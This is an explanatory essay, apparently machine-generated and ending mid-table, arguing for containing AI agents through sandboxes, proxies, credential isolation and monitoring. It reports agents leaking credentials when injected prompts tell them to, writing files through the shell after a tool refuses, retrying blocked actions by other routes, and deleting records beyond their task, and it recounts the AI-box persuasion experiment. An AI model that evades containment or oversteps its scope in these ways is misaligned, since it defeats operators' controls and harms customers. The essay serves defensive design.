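# Containing AI agents instead of trusting them: the argument and where it fails

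## What it means to contain an agent instead of trusting it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Companies use agents to write and repair software, search and sort their records, and operate other programs for employees. Unlike a chatbot, whose wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, an agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file or sending a message outside the company.

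People who deploy an agent can try to keep such harm tolerable by relying on the agent's dispositions, the tendencies it acquired in training. Containment instead limits what the agent can do, whatever its dispositions, and usually adds checks for faults in what it has done. This appeals to engineers because nobody can prove in advance that an agent will act well. The idea goes back to thought experiments about a dangerous AI in a sealed box.

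### Why an agent's conduct varies

Suppose an online shop's payment software sometimes charges a customer twice, and the company asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent consists of a language model and a program that connects the model to tools. The model receives the request as text and produces more text. When that text is a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file or run the tests, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model produces a report that the bug is fixed. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), a proposal for a filter on tool calls, agents differ from systems that only produce text because their calls "change the state of the world", and a single call can wipe a file system.

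Every step of the cycle involves chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given everything it has read and written so far, and the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If at some point editing the payment code has a 97% chance and deleting the failing test has a 3% chance, most runs will edit the code and a few will delete the test. Each choice becomes part of the context for the next, so two runs that began with the same request can end very differently. A developer can turn off the random draw so that the software always picks the most likely token, but a reworded request or a stray comment in a file can still shift the probabilities enough to change which token that is.

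Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a security exercise the company ran on its own model, Claude. A prompt told Claude, among ordinary-looking instructions, to send a user's login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The agent was no more trustworthy in the remaining run, since the model and the prompt were the same.

Engineers call such a system probabilistic because the same input can lead to different actions, so one can describe its behaviour only by how often it takes each action. Those rates matter because, as *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), an analysis of the security of open agent systems, observes, an agent's planning is random but its execution has concrete effects. Research on trust in coding agents has been slow to take this up. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists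 five properties that bear on trust, including "stability", which means consistent behaviour across similar prompts, environments and code. Stability is the only one with no direct counterpart in the two earlier lists of concerns about coding agents that the paper compares.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust people is to depend on their good will towards oneself, and not just on their regular habits or their fear of punishment. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours set their day by his punctual routine. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Katherine Hawley later made the same contrast with a shelf, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts.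 One relies on a shelf to hold a vase, but it makes no sense to feel betrayed if the shelf gives way, because only a trusted party can betray.

Good will may not be what separates trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects objections to that view, including that people trust strangers without presuming good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Hawley's account of trust requires a commitment where Baier's requires good will. It is doubtful that an AI agent qualifies on either account. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophy paper on honesty in AI, discusses Simion and Kelp's proposal that an artefact's functions bring norms it is "obligated" to follow, so that it could be trustworthy in a full sense. The paper is unconvinced that a tool can have commitments, and it leaves open whether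 an AI system could ever be a person.

The engineering debate can leave this open too. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its payment code wants to know what the agent will do. Whether the company could rightly feel betrayed afterwards makes no difference to its customers. The kind of trust it needs is close to what the philosopher Paul Faulkner calls predictive trust, which means relying on another party and believing that they will do as expected. Applied to agents, trust means relying on the agent's own dispositions to keep it from doing harm. This is narrower than reliance in general, because the company also relies on passwords, backups and the colleague who reviews the code.

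Baier's essay is useful here even without the good will. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote, and her illustration was a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers who have stopped trusting one another go on buying, and count on the new security guards to deter the poisoner. Containment makes the same exchange, giving up reliance on a party's dispositions for reliance on an arrangement around that party. (A guard still works through the poisoner's fear, and so through a motive. A sealed jar is the closer parallel.)

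Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the one being trusted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and either can easily exist without the other. The shop may trust an unreliable agent because its last twenty patches were good, or refuse to trust a reliable one. Engineers largely agree on what makes a system trustworthy. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields from telecoms to banking, who agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. The sample is small and was not meant to be representative, but the difficulty the interviewees describe is general. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines called it the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are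 wrong.

Some of the organisations in that study responded by treating the model as untrusted and trusting the architecture around it instead. At one national government's digital service, for instance, the model never receives citizens' raw personal data. Bosch and colleagues call this approach "containment-based trust", which is slightly misleading because the organisations don't trust the model.

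Containing an agent does not necessarily mean distrusting it. Philosophers who discuss monitoring tend to think that close supervision drives out trust. Someone who tails a friend's car to make sure the friend goes straight home is not trusting the friend. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a parent can lend a teenager the car, buy extra insurance, and still trust the teenager. A company can likewise think well of its agent and still contain it. The policy counts as containment because the case for using the agent does not depend on that good opinion.

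### Boundary, scope and authority

Anthropic describes containment as supervising what an agent is able to do, rather than what it does, by enforcing a boundary between what it can and cannot reach. If a shop instructs its agent to leave the customer database alone, the agent becomes less likely to open the database but still can. If the shop runs the agent on a machine with no connection to the database, the agent can't reach it even if it ignores its instructions. In Anthropic's account, training, instructions and filters inside the model all shape what an agent tends to do without changing what it could do.

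A boundary sets a damage limit, the most harm an agent can do while the boundary holds. Engineers call this the blast radius. A boundary may have a gap, a way across that its designers did not intend, because of a flaw or a wrong setting. It also depends on a trusted base, the software, hardware and people that must work correctly for it to hold. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that keeps verifiable records of what agents do. The design trusts nothing about the agent, which may produce arbitrary output, but it assumes that the processor, the storage and the program at the system's core work correctly.

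Where to draw the boundary depends on the difference between an agent's scope and its authority. Its scope is what someone asked it to do, while its authority is everything that its permissions, credentials and connections allow it to do. In the shop, the scope is only to stop the double charges. The authority depends on how the company set the agent up. The easy way is to run it under a developer's account, which gives it access to everything that account can reach, such as the whole code repository, the customer database and perhaps the system for deploying new code. Suppose the agent finds several thousand duplicate charges in the database and deletes them because tidying the records looks like part of the fix. No boundary failed, because the agent stayed within its authority, but it went beyond its scope and the company lost the records it needed for the refunds.

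Baier gives a human example of this. A babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He is allowed anywhere in the house and he means well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because nobody entrusted him with the decoration. Baier's answer is that normal people pick up cues about the limits of what others have entrusted to them. But counting on an agent to pick up such cues again means relying on its dispositions.

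Companies can go some way towards limiting an agent's authority to the scope of its task, but they have to set permissions for files and accounts before the work starts, while the scope is described in ordinary language and its limits become clear only as the work goes on. Even small errands need some discretion. In another of Baier's examples, a child sent to post a letter may find the mailbox sealed and have to do something sensible about it. An agent with only the permissions its task seemed to need at the start may be unable to finish, but extra permissions that let it improvise could also let it do damage.

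Detection looks for faults among the actions that the boundary lets through, and unlike a boundary, it works only with some probability. A fault is an action that is wrong or out of scope, whatever its cause. The cause may be an unlucky random sample from the model, a misread request, a bad disposition or prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 are faults, a base rate of 1%. A check that flags 8 of those 10 has a catch rate of 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 acceptable actions, its false alarm rate is 10%.

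How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work before it is used. V and colleagues imagine the same patch in two settings. In one, a developer reads the patch before accepting it, so the main concern is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. In the other, the agent commits the patch unread. Nobody will notice a subtle error until the software breaks in use, so the main concern is how severe a failure would be.

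### Safety without alignment

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He calls an AGI aligned if it has the motivations its designers intended, and safe if its actual behaviour doesn't lead to what its designers would consider a catastrophic accident. In principle, an AGI could be either one without the other.

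An aligned system can still be unsafe if it is clumsy or if its designers did not think through what they were asking for. The shop's agent might try to do exactly what the company meant and take down the whole payment system in the attempt. A system can also be safe without alignment if its designers do not know what it is trying to do, but its constraints would prevent a catastrophe even if it were trying to cause one. An agent that aims only to make the tests pass, and does not care whether customers pay twice, would fit this description if it worked on a copy of the code and a competent engineer read every line before release.

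Byrnes considers four routes to safety without alignment: shutting the AI in a box, keeping it ignorant of human beings, restricting it to low-impact actions, and building tools instead of agents. A leakproof box seems feasible to him, but an AI is useless if nobody reads its output, and once people read the output and act on it, the AI can affect the world through them. He concludes that all four routes are either implausible or so restrictive that they amount to not building AGI.

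That verdict only partly applies to the agents companies use now. Byrnes is writing about catastrophe from a hypothetical "brain-like" AGI, and a boundary that would be hopeless there may be good enough for an agent that sometimes edits the wrong file. He also doubts AI control, a programme that Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at the research group Redwood Research set out in 2023. It would box an untrusted AI, let it output only source code, and have weaker but more trusted models help people inspect that code. Byrnes doubts it partly because it assumes the AI is a language model, but today's agents are language models. His objection about usefulness still applies to them, because every connection that makes the shop's agent useful also gives it a way to do harm.

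### From the sealed box to the working agent

Computer scientists have studied how to confine ordinary programs since the 1970s. The idea of confining an AI because it might be cleverer than the people confining it came mostly from people thinking about superintelligence. An early full statement of it is Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They considered the most restricted AI they could find a use for, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and reviewed ways people might control it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

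An oracle still poses a risk because someone has to listen to it, and it might persuade that person to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, tested this in 2002 with a role-play that became known as the AI-box experiment. He played the AI, a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they talked by text. In both of the first two games, the gatekeeper agreed to let the AI out. Two role-plays prove little about machines, but they shifted attention from the box's technical barriers to the person guarding it. Much of the literature still focused on the barriers. Roman Yampolskiy, in 2012 and again with James Babcock and János Kramár in 2016, wrote mainly about whether containment was feasible. In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter published a box design with airtight seals and a Faraday cage to block radio signals.

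Almost nobody now keeps a capable AI in a box like that. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access had since become routine because it helped the company's developers get more done. The shop's agent has an opening for every file, account and network address its job requires, whereas the 2012 oracle had one only for its answers. The boundary around the agent has to run through systems the business is using.

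Containment cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong. *The Agent Released*, a chapter of a book on living with systems that nobody can verify, proposes the more modest target that any damage be "bounded, visible, and partly stoppable". For the shop, an agent would be acceptable to use if the work it saves outweighs the harm the company should expect from it, and if the company could survive the worst the agent could do. The shop does not know whether its agent is trustworthy. The agent has produced a run of good patches, but the shop cannot tell what it will do with the next bug, or with an instruction that someone has planted in a file. The question is whether limits and checks can make an agent acceptable to use despite that uncertainty.

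## The argument for containment, premise by premise

People who think they can usually argue along these lines, though few of them set out every step:

1. Testing cannot show that an agent's rate of serious faults is low enough.
2. A boundary limits the harm a fault can do, whatever caused the fault.
3. Checks can catch the faults that happen inside the boundary.
4. The checks can catch them in time for someone to stop or undo them.

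So a company can use the agent without trusting it.

Premise 1 rules out the obvious alternative of testing the agent until its record is good enough to rely on. The conclusion rests on the other three premises, which can partly make up for one another. The shop would hardly need to catch its agent's faults if the boundary kept any fault from costing more than a few dollars, and it would hardly need a boundary if it could catch and reverse every fault. In practice boundaries and checks are both imperfect, so the argument depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how many faults the checks catch, and how much the missed ones cost.

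### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the shop gives its agent n test tasks and finds no serious fault. If the agent's true rate of serious faults is p per task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop can rule out only rates that would have made this result unlikely, which by the usual 95% standard are those for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the highest rate left is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

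After 300 clean tasks, the true rate of serious faults could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean tasks. If the agent commits one serious fault, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million tasks.

A short record of clean actions is weak evidence that an agent will rarely fail. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when an operator should let an agent act without approval, calculates that ten clean actions cannot rule out a true failure rate as high as 25.9%. That does not make failure likely. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally plausible should give the eleventh action about an 8% chance of failing after ten clean actions. The record also shows only how the agent acts under review, but the operator wants to know how it will act without review. Even at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended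 actions will include five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

Testing can still settle some questions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out which claims a safety test of an AI model can support. A run of 299 clean trials is enough to rule out a harm that occurs 1% of the time, so AdvBench, a widely used public test with 520 prompts, is large enough to do this. But it is nearly worthless for rarer harms. A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to produce a clean result as one that does harm once in 2,000, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart.

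Kaur also describes having skilled testers try to provoke the harm, which can reveal more in fewer trials. If their campaign would succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model and one time in ten against a safe one, a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above. Those success rates are hypothetical, and it is hard to see how testers could measure them without models they already knew to be safe or dangerous.

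Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software for uses such as aircraft control, which might be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that good fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

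They also rejected a shortcut popular with engineers, which was to write several versions of a program, let the versions vote, and multiply their failure rates together to get a tiny one. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

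Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) was less pessimistic, showing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he thought it unlikely to be practical in every case.

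In one respect an agent is easier to test than a flight computer, because the shop can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. A large AI developer could afford three million test tasks at a dollar each. But someone would have to judge whether each of the three million results contained a serious fault. The tasks would also have to represent the work the agent will do, including odd files and planted instructions that nobody had thought of. And the developer would have to start the count again whenever it replaced the model.

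Statistical guarantees depend heavily on such assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops certificates for agents on multi-step tasks and warns that the certificates hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a failure rate certified by testing does not limit an agent's later failures if an attacker can still interfere with the agent after testing.

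A proof of good behaviour would make counting unnecessary, but no general method can supply one. *The Agent Released* appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will always be safe. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers do prove things about small ones. But for an agent built on a large language model and given its tasks in ordinary English, nobody has a practical method of proof, or even a precise statement of what to prove.

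Premise 1 therefore holds for rare, serious faults but not for common ones. The shop can run tests to find out whether its agent botches one patch in fifty, but it can't realistically find out whether the agent would wipe the customer database once in a million tasks.

### A limit that holds whatever the cause

Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, illustrates premise 2 with refunds in *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026). Suppose a program outside the agent enforces two rules: no refund may exceed the original price, and no order may receive more than one refund. The shop can then calculate the most it could lose through refunds without knowing anything about the latest prompt injection attack. That amount may be large, since an agent that refunded every order would return everything customers had ever paid. But the shop can compare it with what it could afford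 to lose and, if necessary, cap total refunds per day.

The program would refuse an excessive refund whatever led the agent to attempt it. Preventing the attempt through training means dealing with every possible cause, including undiscovered ones. Brooker doesn't think attackers are the most common problem. In *Music To Build Agents By* (2026), he compares agents to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice. The broom fetches water as ordered and keeps going until the house is flooded. Agents are useful because they persist and find ways around obstacles, and Brooker thinks this is also why they need limits, increasingly so as models improve.

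Premise 2 holds only if the agent cannot reach the controls. Microsoft wrote in an engineering post that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". The limit must also cover every route to the harm, because rules on the refund tool won't prevent it if the agent can write directly to the payments database.

A damage limit also reduces what testing has to show. Butler and Finelli saw two ways out of their difficulty and disliked both. One was to accept a lower standard of reliability, and the other was to give up trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment. A boundary can make the lower standard acceptable. Suppose the shop will tolerate an average loss of $10 per task from serious faults. If one fault could cost $10 million, the fault rate must be below one in a million, and showing that takes three million clean tasks. If a boundary limits the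 cost of a fault to $10,000, a rate of one in 1,000 is low enough, and showing that takes only 3,000 clean tasks.

### Catching the faults that remain

The agent that deleted the duplicate charges had permission to delete them, so no boundary stopped it. Premise 3 requires a check, by a person or a program, that can tell such a deletion from ordinary work. The check can't rely on the agent's own report, because an agent that thinks it was tidying up will say so.

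Premise 4 adds that the check must catch a fault before the damage becomes irreversible. If the check flags the deletion the same day and the shop has last night's backup, restoring what was deleted takes someone a few hours. If the flag comes after the shop has overwritten its backups, it can only help prevent the next fault. Some actions, such as emailing every customer, can't be undone, so the check has to happen before the agent acts.

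A catch rate is itself a test result, but premise 1 need not undermine premise 3, because the shop needs only a rough figure. It needs to know whether the check catches roughly 80% of faults or roughly 50%, not whether it misses only one in a million. About 340 sample faults are enough to measure a rate near 80% to within four or five percentage points. It is harder to ensure that the sample faults resemble the ones the agent will actually commit.

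### Putting a price on the remaining risk

In a talk published as *It's time to be right*, Brooker sorts an agent's defects by how frequent and how serious they are, and asks for benchmarks that measure severity instead of just pass or fail. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent in the same way, into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. With a catch rate added, the expected loss over a period is

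n · p · [d · r + (1 − d) · D]

Here n is the number of tasks, p is the fault rate per task, and d is the share of faults that the checks catch in time. The average loss from a fault is r if the checks catch it and D if they miss it. So n · p is the expected number of faults, and the bracket is the average loss from each.

Suppose the agent does 10,000 tasks in a year, with a fault rate of one in 1,000. A caught fault costs $100 to fix, and a missed one costs $10,000. Suppose also that 83% of faults are caught, about the rate Anthropic reports for an automatic check in its coding agent. The shop should expect ten faults at an average cost of $1,783 each, or $17,830 in all. Missed faults account for $17,000 of that.

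Suppose the shop tightens the boundary, for example by letting the agent change only one day's payment records at a time, so that a missed fault costs $1,000. The expected loss falls to $2,530. To get the same result without a tighter boundary, either the developer would have to cut the fault rate sevenfold through training alone, to about one in 7,000, or the shop would have to reach a catch rate of about 98.5% through better checks alone. The lower fault rate would be hard to confirm, because the rule of three requires about 21,000 tasks without a fault. The shop can inspect a limit on file permissions in an afternoon, though it may overlook a gap.

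These numbers are illustrative, and different numbers would favour training. Once a missed fault costs $1,000, caught faults make up a third of the expected loss, and tightening the boundary further doesn't reduce that part. Even if missed faults cost nothing, the shop would lose $830 a year on caught ones, which it could reduce only through fewer faults or cheaper repairs. The formula leaves out false alarms, the cost of running the checks, and the work an agent can't do when its boundary is too tight.

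An average can mislead when a few losses are enormous. Brooker, partly as a joke, draws the spread of an agent's results as a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with tails so heavy that it has no average. If the shop's losses followed such a curve, the shop would have no value to use for D. A firm damage limit solves this problem, because losses that cannot exceed a fixed amount always have an average.

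### Average losses and the worst case

The conclusion that a company can use an agent without trusting it could mean that losses are tolerable at the fault rate the company has observed (the average-case reading), or that the harm would be tolerable even if the agent tried to do harm on every task (the worst-case reading).

The formula supports only the average-case conclusion, and a company that relies on it still trusts its agent, though less than it would without a boundary. The fault rate of one in 1,000 describes how the agent tends to behave under the conditions in which the rate was measured. A shop that plans for ten faults a year is relying on those tendencies to keep the other 9,990 tasks free of faults.

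The agent's fault rate also varies with conditions. Anthropic reports that prompt injection attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. The right figure for the shop depends on whether anyone is trying to attack it, and how hard.

Setting p to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged greatly understates the worst-case loss, because the formula treats the catch rate and the cost of a missed fault as independent of what the agent chooses to do. With missed faults at $10,000 each, that calculation gives a loss of about $17.8 million. But an agent trying to do harm would favour actions that the checks tend to miss, which lowers d. Among those it would pick the most destructive, which raises D from the average cost of a missed fault to the damage limit. If the checks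 caught nothing and the limit were $10,000 per task, the shop could lose $100 million.

A limit of $1,000 per task still allows a loss of $10 million over 10,000 tasks. Bounding the worst case therefore requires a limit on total harm, such as a daily cap on refunds, as well as a limit on each action. The checks support that bound only to the extent that they work against an agent trying to get past them.

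The catch rate can fall without any bad intent. An agent that is only trying to finish its task may try another route when the check blocks an action. If each route had an independent 17% chance of getting past the check, an agent that tried five of them would get at least one through 61% of the time. A company that measured its check on single, accidental mistakes would not anticipate this drop.

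### Who makes the case, and how strongly

Anthropic's engineers argue mostly from the average case. They write that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, while the potential damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Since not using agents also means giving up more and more, they look for ways to cap the damage. They advise containing the agent through its environment first and steering the model's behaviour second, and they expect some risk to remain even with both. They say Anthropic held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because the damage it could do was too great, so their case for deployment depends on the cap being low enough.

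Brooker makes a stronger claim about a narrower subject. He accepts that alignment work and careful prompting help agents succeed, but calls them "insufficient for safety". He argues that only exact rules enforced outside the agent let a company reason with certainty about what the agent can do. He is mainly concerned with actions agents take through tools, and says much less about the harm they can do with words.

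The boldest version comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He published it on X in October 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents in which, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), their models acted in unintended ways. (All three cases come from companies that sell agents or the tools for containing them, which is a reason to look hard at the arguments but doesn't make them wrong.)

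Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, starts from the fact that engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions, and they remain responsible for the results whatever the supplier has assured them. Nadella therefore proposes to set "the hard problem of alignment" aside and treat models as insider risks, the way a security department treats employees with powerful access. Companies already manage those employees by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. He argues that models belong in the same category because any capable actor inside a company, malicious or not, can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

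Nadella says the controls on what a model can reach must sit outside the model, a principle he traces to 1970s information security. Models can usefully test one another, but he warns that a company that relies on this may end up with one opaque system monitoring another. He also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task. The brake is useful only if that person notices the trouble in time, which is the subject of premise 4.

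The comparison with insiders supports premise 2 well. Banks let thousands of people handle money without being able to vouch for each of them, partly because no single clerk can move very much. But banks also interview their clerks, check references, and rely on fear of dismissal and prison. Little of that carries over to an agent. Clerks also differ from one another, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a planted instruction that works on one copy may well work on all of them. Nadella's answer is that no important outcome should depend on a single model. That should help, but the experiment with 27 versions of one program suggests that different models may not fail independently.

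Nadella also goes further than most employers do with their staff. He wants companies to "assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start", and he thinks the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". The first claim commits him to the worst-case conclusion that a company's boundary must hold even when the agent is working against it.

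## Boundaries that do not depend on the agent

A boundary meant to contain an agent cannot rely on the agent's cooperation. Computer scientists worked out what this requires in the early 1970s, when people who did not trust one another began to share computers. They were concerned with ordinary programs whose authors might be thieves or spies.

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the customer controls which files the program can open, it may still do its job badly or pass the data to the program's owner. Bad work leaves wrong results as evidence, but the customer will probably never find out about a leak. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

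He observed that confinement is "a constraint" that someone can impose while a program runs, not "an intrinsic property of a program", so the customer doesn't need to know the program's purposes. A confined program may stop working, but it can't leak information.

Lampson rejected the simplest way to confine a program, forbidding it to call any other program, as impractical. Even reading a file means calling the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files and devices. So the customer has to trust the supervisor and confine every untrusted program that the confined one calls. The supervisor must also guard against some unlikely leaks. For instance, the program's owner has to see the bill for the service, and the program could encode a little information in the amount. Lampson thought a supervisor could block or at least narrow such channels, but he doubted that any rigorous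 method would find them all.

An agent's legitimate output can leak much more data than a bill can. The shop's agent, for example, has to deliver a patch, which could carry out a lot of data.

### A check the agent cannot avoid

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed enforcing access rules with a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a file, device or program with a list of what the user is allowed to do. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and it had to assume that a legitimate user might be hostile.

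The mechanism must meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch it off. It must always be invoked, because everyone has to trust any program that can skip the check. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it meets the first two.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs read and wrote files by calling the supervisor, which ran mostly with that check suspended. One could count the supervisor as part of the monitor, but with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into the system several times.

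Anderson wrote that when a skilled team cannot break into a system, the only conclusion is that the state of its security is unknown. A clean test record is weak evidence about a boundary for much the same reason that it is weak evidence about an agent. But a boundary has the advantage that people can make it small enough to inspect.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, restates Anderson's second condition and enforces a boundary by requiring a check on every access to every object. Another, least privilege, determines where to put the boundary by limiting every program and user to the privileges needed for the job.

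They also advised listing what a program may do instead of what it may not. If the shop leaves a necessary address off a list of permitted ones, the agent's work stops and somebody notices. A dangerous address missing from a list of forbidden ones goes unnoticed until the agent connects to it.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve for agents because they have so many ways to act. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that a gate mediates everything only if the agent has no other way to act, so the gate needs isolation around it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that access checks were built into individual tools rather than applied to the whole running program. When the file-editing tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the command line.

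### One action, layer by layer

Suppose the shop's agent has fixed the double charges and runs a command to push its patch to the online service that hosts the shop's code. The shop has put five layers between the agent and that service. Anthropic uses all five across its products, in various combinations.

The first layer is tool permission, where the program that connects the model to its tools decides whether to run a command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve most commands and any change to a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check is taking over this decision by default on several paid plans. A push is routine, so the user or the automated check would probably approve it. But both can misjudge what a command will do, and users stop reading the requests after a while. Unless tool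 permission consists of fixed rules, it therefore works more like a check that misses some harmful commands than like a boundary.

Once the command starts, the operating system applies the second layer, a process sandbox, which limits what a running program and every program it starts can do. The limits have to cover both because a push can start other programs, such as a script that runs the tests first. Anthropic's October 2025 post *Beyond permission prompts* describes the version in Claude Code. Whenever one of these programs tries to change a file, the operating system allows the change if the file is inside the project folder and refuses it otherwise. The push needs only the project folder, so it passes, but a test script that tried to alter the computer's system settings would fail.

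The third layer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple form in which a special processor register holds the starting point and length of the block of memory that the virtual machine may use. The hardware checks every memory reference against those two numbers, and only the supervisor can change them. Similar checks apply to disk storage. Modern virtual machines are more elaborate, but programs inside them still cannot refer to anything outside except what someone has deliberately shared. The shop has shared the project folder, so the push passes again. If a flaw in the process sandbox let the test script escape, the simulated computer would still contain no customer database.

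Next the push has to reach the network. All traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to destinations on an approved list. The code-hosting service is on the list, so the connection goes through. The proxy checks only the destination, so it would also let through a copy of the customer records sent to that service.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit both file access and network access, because neither limit is effective without the other. An agent with open network access could send out any secret file it can read, and one that can change any file could tamper with the sandbox to gain network access.

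The hosting service accepts a push only with a valid credential, and the fifth layer keeps that credential away from the agent. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds a substitute credential with limited powers. A second proxy verifies the substitute and checks that the push is going to the right repository and the right branch (a separate line of work within the code). If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real credential and forwards the request. The agent can therefore push to its own branch but not to the branch that runs the live shop.

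An agent that never holds the real credential can't reveal it, even if someone persuades it to try. In the security exercise where Claude gave away a user's credentials, the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the transmission.

None of the five layers checks whether the patch is correct, so a patch that charged every customer three times would reach the branch as easily as a correct one.

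### Why instructions and training are different

The shop could instead write "push only to your own branch" in the agent's instructions. This would take a minute, and the agent would usually comply. But Li and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt are not a reference monitor, because they meet none of Anderson's three conditions. Nothing forces the model to consult the rule before it acts. Other text that the model reads can weaken the rule's influence, and nobody can analyse a large model completely enough to know when it will follow the rule.

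Some agents depend heavily on such rules. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents that people run on their own machines and extend with other people's add-ons. The agents kept their security guidance in text files, which steered the model but enforced nothing. They also had real controls on file access, but in all four agents those controls ran with the same privileges as the component that processed incoming text. An operating system would separate the two so that a program that read malicious text could not interfere with the controls.

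Training can reduce the number of faults that reach a boundary. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use no more authority than its task required. In a follow-up study of 400 tasks, the rate of events in which the model exceeded that authority fell by 6.99 percentage points with this training, and the model kept its earlier abilities. Tu and Tu regard training as an addition to permission gates and sandboxes, not a replacement for them.

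### Three products, three boundaries

Anthropic sells three agent products to different kinds of user, and it draws the boundary differently in each.

| Design | Damage limit | Cost | Reliance on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on a server (claude.ai) | The container, on Anthropic's own machines | Starting a container; no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | None |
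| Sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | The local project folder | Little delay | Must understand commands to judge requests for exceptions |
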